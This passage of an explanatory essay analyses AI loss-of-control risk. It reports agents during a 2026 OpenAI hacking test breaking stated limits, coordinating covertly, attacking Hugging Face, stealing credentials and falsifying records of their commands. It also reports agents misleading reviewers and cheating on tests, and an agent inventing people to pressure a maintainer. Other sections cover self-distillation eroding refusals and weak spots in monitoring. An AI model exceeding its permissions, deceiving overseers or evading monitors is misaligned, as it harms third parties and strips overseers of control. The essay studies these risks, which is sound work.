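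Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula as shorthand, with no measurements, and nobody has a common scale for its two quantities. They also warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. A system on an isolated computer could become twice as capable while its safeguards stay the same, and the isolation might still be enough. Control may also be inadequate when the gap is steady or narrowing, because the arrangement may have been unsafe from the start and the gap may not have narrowed enough. A single total could also hide a serious weakness. For example, a company could double its monitoring staff and still leave open the one route through which a system could copy itself out.

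A more practical measure is the delay between a change in the systems and an adequate response. If a company upgrades its systems every two weeks but needs six weeks to assess each upgrade, it will always be running versions that nobody has finished assessing. The example is plausible, because the tenfold speed-up calculated by Chan and colleagues ends with software efficiency doubling about every two weeks. But existing restrictions may cover the changes, and the company can also hold back each upgrade until it has been assessed, though a company with rivals might not wait.

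### Flawed systems that build their successors

Self-improving AI poses a danger that other technologies don't, because it helps design its own next version. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI passes its flaws to a more capable successor. The AI could tamper with the training data or with the model that assigns rewards, and rig the tests so that nobody notices. All of this requires an AI that schemes, meaning that it works towards a hidden goal.

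*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that flaws can also accumulate without any scheming. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus an extra cue, the student receives only the request, and training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers used harmless cues, such as the single word "Excellent", and 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely.

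After repeated rounds, the models also complied with most harmful requests of other kinds. On a separate set of 440 requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Alibaba's Qwen3. The cue "I like Owls" also made both models much less safe. Even feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64%. The increase grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 32 billion parameters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, which in effect determine whether the model refuses, and that each round amplifies the shift.

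The result is limited evidence for premise 4. Harmless requests chosen at random didn't have this effect, and the team had to search for ones that did. They also reported each model at the stage of training where it scored as most harmful, leaving out stages where it produced too much nonsense. Most importantly, the models lost a restraint that their developers had built in, but they became more obedient to users. The experiment therefore shows that an intended trait can wear away over successive rounds of training even when the first round's data contain only safe answers, but it doesn't show that self-improvement produces a wish for power.

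Abdel Sadek and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in *Nature*, where a model that liked owls passed this preference to another model through unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. In that case, the first model had the preference from the beginning. Together, the two findings mean that someone reading the training data may miss both an inherited flaw and a new one.

### The handover problem

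Small risks could add up over many generations. Suppose that each system has a 99% chance of passing the intended goals on to its successor, that errors are independent, and that nobody repairs them. The chance that the goals survive n generations is then 0.99^n, which is about 90% after 10 generations, 61% after 50, and just under 50% after 69. The chance of surviving 50 generations would be about 95% if each system had a 99.9% chance of passing the goals on, and about 8% if it had a 95% chance.

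Nobody has measured this probability, so the calculation shows how risk compounds across handovers but is not a forecast. The number of handovers is also uncertain. The tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months, so if each generation takes three months, there would be only about six. With a 99% chance of success at each handover, the chance that all six succeed is 94%. But to make the same total progress in fewer generations, each generation must improve more, which probably makes each handover riskier.

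The assumption that matters most is that nobody repairs errors. Let q be the chance, in each generation, that someone detects and repairs a flaw inherited from earlier ones. If a(n) is the probability that generation n has the intended goals, then

a(n + 1) = 0.99 × a(n) + q × (1 − a(n))

| Chance of repair per generation (q) | Intended goals after 50 generations | After 200 generations |
|---|---|---|
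| 0 | 61% | 13% |
| 1% | 68% | 51% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

The probability falls towards zero as the chain gets longer, unless each generation has some chance q of catching and repairing a flaw, in which case it settles at q / (0.01 + q). Even a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw in each generation changes the outcome more than many additional handovers do.

However, a flaw has to be repaired before the system is beyond correction. Suppose q is 50%, but a flawed system also has a 5% chance in each generation of putting itself permanently beyond correction. The chance that this has happened is about 4% after 50 generations and 36% after 500. Even a chain with good repair can eventually fail if some failures are irreversible, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5.

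The assumption that handovers are independent is also doubtful, and dropping it could raise or lower the chance of success. If every handover uses the same method, and that method either works every time or never does, the whole chain succeeds with probability 99%. But similar systems also tend to miss the same errors, which lowers q. By Bostrom's reasoning, q could be lowest where it matters, because a system with other goals has as much reason to protect them as a system with the intended goals has to pass those on intact.

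There has been some work on both halves of the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys mathematical studies of how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. The results on whether such agents keep their goals hold only for idealized agents, and any guarantee needs rechecking once the improvement process itself changes. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a system drifts from its intended goals in each cycle, with alarm thresholds learned from earlier measurements. This could raise q, but only for the kinds of drift that the measurements detect.

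### Can AI do the alignment research?

AI could also speed up finding and fixing flaws. If millions of automated researchers can improve AI systems, some of them can work on alignment, and methods of control might then improve along with capability. Early results are better than many people expected.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People would face this problem with a superintelligence. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers each method closed. Anthropic reports that on one set of conversations, the agents closed 97% of the gap and outperformed human researchers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

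*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make small open models less prone to ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating to get a reward. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

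For comparison, 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had a single attempt and each winning automated method was the best of about 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so automation makes it affordable to try 150 methods.

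In an experiment that comes close to the handover problem, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65% in a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. So a weaker system can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for flaws that people already know how to measure.

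A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the tests.

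The strongest version of the hopeful case combines these results with Heylighen's view. On this view, AI systems have no ambitions of their own, their flaws are side effects of training, and cheap automated researchers find and repair those flaws faster than new ones appear. In the calculation above, this would mean that handovers rarely fail and q is high. The evidence does not rule this out.

The main difficulty is that some safety judgements can't be scored the way the failures in these experiments were. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a chain in which each generation of agents helps produce the safety assessment for the next. The agents would have to judge how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts behaviour in the world, and how to combine hundreds of findings into a single probability. People make systematic errors on such questions, so agents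 trained to satisfy human reviewers would learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

Adding evidence might not help much. Ten papers may each conclude that the next system is safe, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they provide little more evidence than one. Copies of a single model are especially likely to share such a theory. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover that a result is wrong when they try to build on it, but here they might discover it only after a misaligned system is already in use. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside, which makes their argument more troubling, because even honest and hard-working agents could produce a convincing safety case that is wrong.

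### The last human step

Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. Somebody has to create the AI that will do the research and make sure it has the right goals. That is itself alignment work, and everything afterwards would depend on how well people had done it, because it would be the last they ever did. Conitzer would rather have automated alignment research than nothing if the self-improvement loop starts anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

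He considers one exception. If the automated researchers could simulate people faithfully, they could keep consulting the simulations, which would arguably count as further human input. Nobody can build such simulations today. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, and that model would be part of the system whose alignment is in question.

The objection is strongest against full automation. As long as people still judge some of the results, a mistake in the first system can still be corrected, and the repair rate in the calculation stays above zero. How long people could keep judging results depends on what the loop produces. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting the loop would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI didn't send out probes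 to take over most of the universe. He concluded that the members had different futures in mind, and distinguished three levels.

At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of today's. It easily breaks into computers and proves theorems, but affects the physical world only through existing connections, such as automated laboratories. At the second, it acts in the physical world on its own, running robot factories and perhaps building new ones, while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. At the third, its concepts are beyond human understanding, so people see the world changing but can't grasp what is happening.

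Better computer security would be a sensible way to prepare for the first level but would do little about the third. Anthropic's published account of self-improvement, in which elections and drug trials still take as long as ever, does not seem to Conitzer to describe the third level, or perhaps even the second. He doesn't claim to know which level is likely, and isn't sure that anyone has given the question much thought.

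At the third level, even a well-meaning AI that wanted to consult people could not do so usefully. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't give a useful opinion on the move, and even afterward it won't know what the alternative was. If people were in the dog's position, they could no longer tell a faithful system from a flawed one, and the only human judgment that still mattered would be the one made before the process began.

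## What have real incidents and tests shown about human control?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents were responsible. Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute caught agents trying to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. People ended both incidents. These incidents are the closest so far to a real-world test of premise 4, that AI systems stop following human instructions and nobody halts the process in time.

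### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use only that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the agents' full capability.

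Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents still rarely gave up. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Stuck agents discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

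METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 1,200 agents used the message board in five days. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents wrongly concluded from the published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to make a cheat look like a legitimate solution.

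One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Some searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might contain clues about the scorer. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, took credentials and copied a limited amount of private data, but none of this raised their scores.

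Many of the agents recognized that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead because it served the goal. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR counted 533 agents as active on the board in this period, and more than 90% of them joined in.

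### How people found and ended it

OpenAI also published a technical report, which gives most of the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during a training run | Nothing |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to the test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
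| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19 July | Took over a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
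| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all use of the research model |

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the alert that ended the tests. Staff had seen signs of trouble several times during that period. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the server to communicate, but they let the test run. The people handling the July outage didn't know what the message board meant.

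Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Other AI tools then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a freely available model on its own machines.

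The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut it off. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended around the start of 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Even after those agents stopped, the keys that earlier agents had left on the server still worked. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI locked away the research model and related models, but on 29 July it found a version it had missed.

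### What OpenAI had left switched off

OpenAI monitors many of its training runs with a system that reads the models' written reasoning, but it had not applied this system to the cybersecurity tests. The company says the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Both results suggest that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm. But the first result benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after the incident and knew what to look for.

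During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had also increasingly probed off-limits systems and exchanged unauthorized messages. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in tests. Safeguards added afterwards can restrain such a tendency but don't remove it.

The agents also falsified records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a false record can mislead a human reader too.

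In its inquiry, METR struggled to check work on this scale. Three people had six days to review transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that these agents lied, but it can't rule this out. The agents did make mistakes, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

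### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

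AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape from anything. It had also disabled the developers' safeguards, and in several runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But an agent sometimes acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

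In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Do models seek power when they don't need it?

Both incidents arose in hacking tests, where the agents were supposed to attack something. To measure motive in more ordinary work, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of an isolated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten maintenance tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Every task had a legitimate solution but also gave the model a chance to gain more access than it needed. For example, a model that had to create a read-only account for an auditor could also give itself unlimited administrator rights.

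The researchers defined power-seeking as any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. They compared four conditions that varied two parts of the instructions: a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. AI judges read the commands and the models' stated reasons. The judges flagged too much, so the researchers corrected the power-seeking rates using cases that people had labelled.

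Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates aren't due to judges missing obvious cases. Cheating on the tests and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced than power-seeking.

These results are evidence against the idea that current models grab power whenever they can, but they are less informative about rare behaviour. Each model did about 400 tasks, and a model that sought power once in every thousand would have a 67% chance of never doing so in 400. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, which gave rare behaviour more chances to appear. The agents also faced different pressures, because a legitimate solution always existed in *SysAdmin*, whereas most of the agents behind the Hugging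 Face attack had none. Azarm and colleagues tested whether models take power they don't need, while the attack showed what some models do when they see no permitted way to succeed.

### Can people still see what the models are doing?

In May 2026, AISI judged that existing methods of oversight largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. Many of these methods depend on features of current systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. By July, AISI had found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

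Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. A model that cheats without mentioning it is a particular problem for monitors like OpenAI's, which rely heavily on agents writing down what they are doing. The agents behind the July attack often did so, but later agents may not.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine measurements of inclination and ability into a single score:

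Risk = M × C × E

M stands for misaligned motives, C for the capability to do harm and E for the ability to evade monitoring. Risk is the product of the three, so a model that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.04. If its evasion score rises to 0.4, its risk quadruples to 0.16. On this view, declining oversight makes a model more dangerous even if its motives stay the same.

The researchers scored 13 models on short tests of these factors. They then ran 400 longer simulations, in which a model failed if it achieved a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The models' scores correlated strongly with their average failure rates (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match), and less strongly when each scenario was taken separately (0.57). Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable but Gemini failed more often. The score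 seems useful for comparing models. But the researchers built the simulations from the same traits that the short tests measure, so the correlation shows only that one set of tests predicts another. Nobody can check whether the score predicts real cases of irreversible loss, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, people could fully observe only once it was too late.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

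OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and Chan and colleagues cite it to illustrate how misaligned systems could get around containment. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the scale of the attack and by the agents' cooperation, deception and ambitious plans. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

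Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* suggest something similar. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the important issues. A plainer description is that OpenAI and AISI gave persistent software very hard or impossible tasks, removed its usual safeguards and left a way out, and the software kept working on its tasks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online.

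This reading is right about the agents' goals. Nothing in the published accounts shows an agent pursuing independence or power for its own sake, and "rogue" wrongly suggests a rebellion. The reading is less convincing about the Hugging Face agents' instructions, which told them to use only one specified weakness. The agents reasoned about their limits in writing, then went beyond them while still pursuing the goal. Some also sacrificed their own results for a group that no person had set up. Moody concedes that it is hard to describe this behaviour without human terms, and he takes the researchers' alarm seriously.

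Hugging Face discovered the July attack, reported it to the police and announced it before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that the attack was the publicity stunt some commentators suspected.

The choice of word may not matter much to premise 4, because a system that ignores restrictions to finish its assigned task could cause as much trouble as one with goals of its own. But the plainer description suggests easier remedies, such as better security, solvable tasks and training that rewards agents for stopping when stuck. If those remedies work on later models, Moody's side will look stronger.

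### Evidence from incidents that people ended

The incidents show that the first half of premise 4 holds in a limited form. Current agents sometimes recognize a restriction and break it, and large numbers of them can do so together. They acquired access, credentials and computing resources because these helped with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. This supports the second of the three claims that Thorstad distinguishes, that agents will pursue power, at least under pressure, but not the third, that they will pursue enough power to disempower humanity.

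People did halt the agents, though late, so human control was not permanently lost. OpenAI had lost track of what its agents were doing, but it could still stop their runs once it understood what was happening. The delay was mainly a failure of oversight, made worse by missing monitors and a poor decision in June. The agents did little to hide from people. A company can correct such mistakes fairly easily, but these happened at a leading developer that already knew its models cheated.

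It is also unclear how common such incidents are. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator's name. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

That people ended the known incidents is weak evidence about far more capable systems, because people could probably stop today's agents whether or not they could stop their successors. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that much stronger systems will escape control for good. They might expect people to be able to end 95% of incidents with today's weaker agents if stronger systems do pose that danger, and 99% if they don't. Learning that people ended an incident then lowers the 30% only to about 29%. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would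 be reviewing the record like this if an incident had ended in permanent loss of control.

The agents' bad behaviour is weak evidence in the other direction, for a similar reason. It occurred with safeguards off, and developers may train it away before systems become much stronger. The agents also crashed the server they depended on, interfered with one another's work and set off several alerts. A far more capable system could avoid those mistakes if it tried something similar, but the incidents don't show whether it would try.

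## Does the danger depend on the rise being fast?

In 2026, almost ten weeks passed before OpenAI began to stop its misbehaving agents. If AI research had been moving ten times as fast, about two years' worth of progress would have happened in that time, and the agents' successors might have been in use before anyone understood what the agents had done. Speed makes control harder, but people could also lose control during a slow rise, partly for different reasons.

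### What speed adds

Developers find many faults only after release. When users discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, the developer can fix it in the next version. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA points out that developers could keep fixing faults this way in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, a system might become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready, so developers might have to find every such fault in advance.

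Laws take longer to make than software fixes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A slow rise in capability eases this dilemma, because evidence can arrive while the systems are still fairly weak. If progress were ten times faster than today, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

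Speed also turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, as at the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, the leader's software is about 90 times as efficient. A single project might then be able to overpower everyone else, and a fault in its systems would affect everyone. The rival could still catch up by stealing the leader's software, and the lead would shrink if the leader ran into a bottleneck first.

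### What counts as fast

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would transform the economy within a few years. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up in about 17 months would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it could be part of a fast takeoff on Christiano's if it came before AI had much effect on the economy. The dispute is therefore largely about how weaker AI systems change the world before superintelligence arrives, and less about how many months the rise takes.

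### Yudkowsky against Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began this debate in 2008 and later collected it in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden rise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*.

Hanson's main reason is that innovation usually consists of many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he notes that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, does not come in big lumps in any field. A single team is therefore unlikely to find one insight that puts it far ahead. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also argues that any one AI would be insignificant beside an economy of billions of people, so the world economy would contribute more to AI progress than the AI would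 by improving itself.

Hanson's version is gradual but still fast. He has predicted that the world economy will eventually double every one to twelve months. He expects the transition to an AI-dominated economy to last about a decade. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he considers this "plenty of time" for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

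Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, gives the foom story a probability of much less than one percent because it requires too many unlikely assumptions. One AI must find a far faster way to improve itself, and the method must work across many tasks and through enormous gains. The AI must also turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals must change radically as it grows. The five-premise argument requires less. Many systems can contribute to the improvement, using many methods, and a system's goals needn't change during the rise if they were wrong at the start. Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks far too late now, but his point about small steps doesn't depend on the date.

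Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Companies try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. He therefore expects superintelligence to emerge in a world that weaker AI has already transformed, and where most people are probably alarmed.

In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky answered this post passage by passage. His main counterexample is chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano explains this by saying that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still opened up a huge range of new abilities,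 so such changes exist and AI developers could come across one.

He adds that steady progress in technology can have sudden effects. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would have a reason to wait, and a reason to act once it could hide all of them. Weaker systems may also have little economic effect because of regulation. If AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly get it sooner, since most of the delay comes from approval. Yudkowsky predicts that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". There could be early warnings, but he expects people to misread many of them. If a system learned to avoid actions that its operators would object to, they might conclude that it was well behaved.

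Events up to late 2026 support parts of both accounts. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so weaker systems have spread widely, as Christiano expected. The July incidents were also a visible warning from agents that were far from able to take over. But the OpenAI staff who found the message board in June let the test continue, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. None of this shows what a system would do if it could hide its actions completely.

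A clearer test, suggested by a commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, is how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the world. Revenue of tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense very likely. If it were tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend heavily on how investors valued AI companies.

### Gradual disempowerment

If Hanson or Christiano is right, people may have years to respond to each new generation of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control without a sudden jump in capability or AI systems conspiring to seize power.

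The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people to function. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. In the United States, labour's pay has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI can do all this work better or more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes.

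Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, and automated surveillance and policing would make it harder to overthrow.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human review of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman says that AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and that the same might be true of militaries and governments.

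Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas and customs that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out with the communities that held them. If AI systems create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful ideology could persist without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people will need time to develop "cultural antibodies", such as widespread wariness of AI propaganda, and that the propaganda will keep improving in the meantime.

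Governments, markets and culture may not keep each other in check, and fixing one can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

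The early stages might feel like success. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People might stay rich and lose only their influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes another kind of slow loss, in which many smaller disruptions, involving many AI systems, weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment needs no such event, though *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that it could still take only a few years. That essay treats aligning AI as the first of two problems. The second is keeping people in control when AI outperforms them by a growing margin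 in nearly everything.

### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by deceiving their overseers or locking them out. In a passive loss, people give up control. Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid. The loss is active if the system blocks the engineers' commands, and passive if the commands still work but no engineer understands the grid well enough to dare use them.

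*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* consider both possibilities. The second argues that people will give most important decisions to AI if it becomes much better at making them, and that AI could use the same skill to gain control of other decisions through manipulation. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* expects a mixture of the two. It describes a manager whose AI gives such good advice that the manager ends up only clicking "yes, go ahead", until turning off the AI is as impossible as turning off the internet.

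Passive loss doesn't require misalignment in individual systems. Every AI could do what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want. Premise 4 would then be false as stated, because the systems would still follow instructions. People would nevertheless have lost control of the outcome. Passive loss can also make active loss easier. For example, a company that has automated its security team has fewer people who might notice an AI breaking the rules.

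### Control Inversion

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligence would end human control through both conflict and delegation. His *Control Inversion* (2025) says meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. A system whose goals conflicted with people's would resist control, and people would lose. Even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to control in a meaningful way, and competition would push developers to delegate more to it. Aguirre concludes that such AI would absorb power from its owners instead of giving them more.

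The problem of speed resembles that of a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A decision that takes the executive a week holds up the company for almost a year. *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) explains that even well-meaning staff would start to work around such a boss.

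The analogy is persuasive about approving individual decisions, but control doesn't always require approving each one. A company's board may meet only a few times a year and still control the company by setting budgets and replacing managers. But boards rely on auditors who can keep up with the managers. The auditors of a superintelligence would probably have to be AI systems too, and people would need some reason to trust them.

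Aguirre expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, but the analogy doesn't depend on this. Progress could take 30 years and still end with machines that work 50 times as fast as people. A slow takeoff would give people more time to prepare, but the machines would be just as fast. Aguirre allows that people might be able to control superintelligence if they expanded its capability gradually and mathematically verified its safety, but says this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

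### Correction during a slow rise

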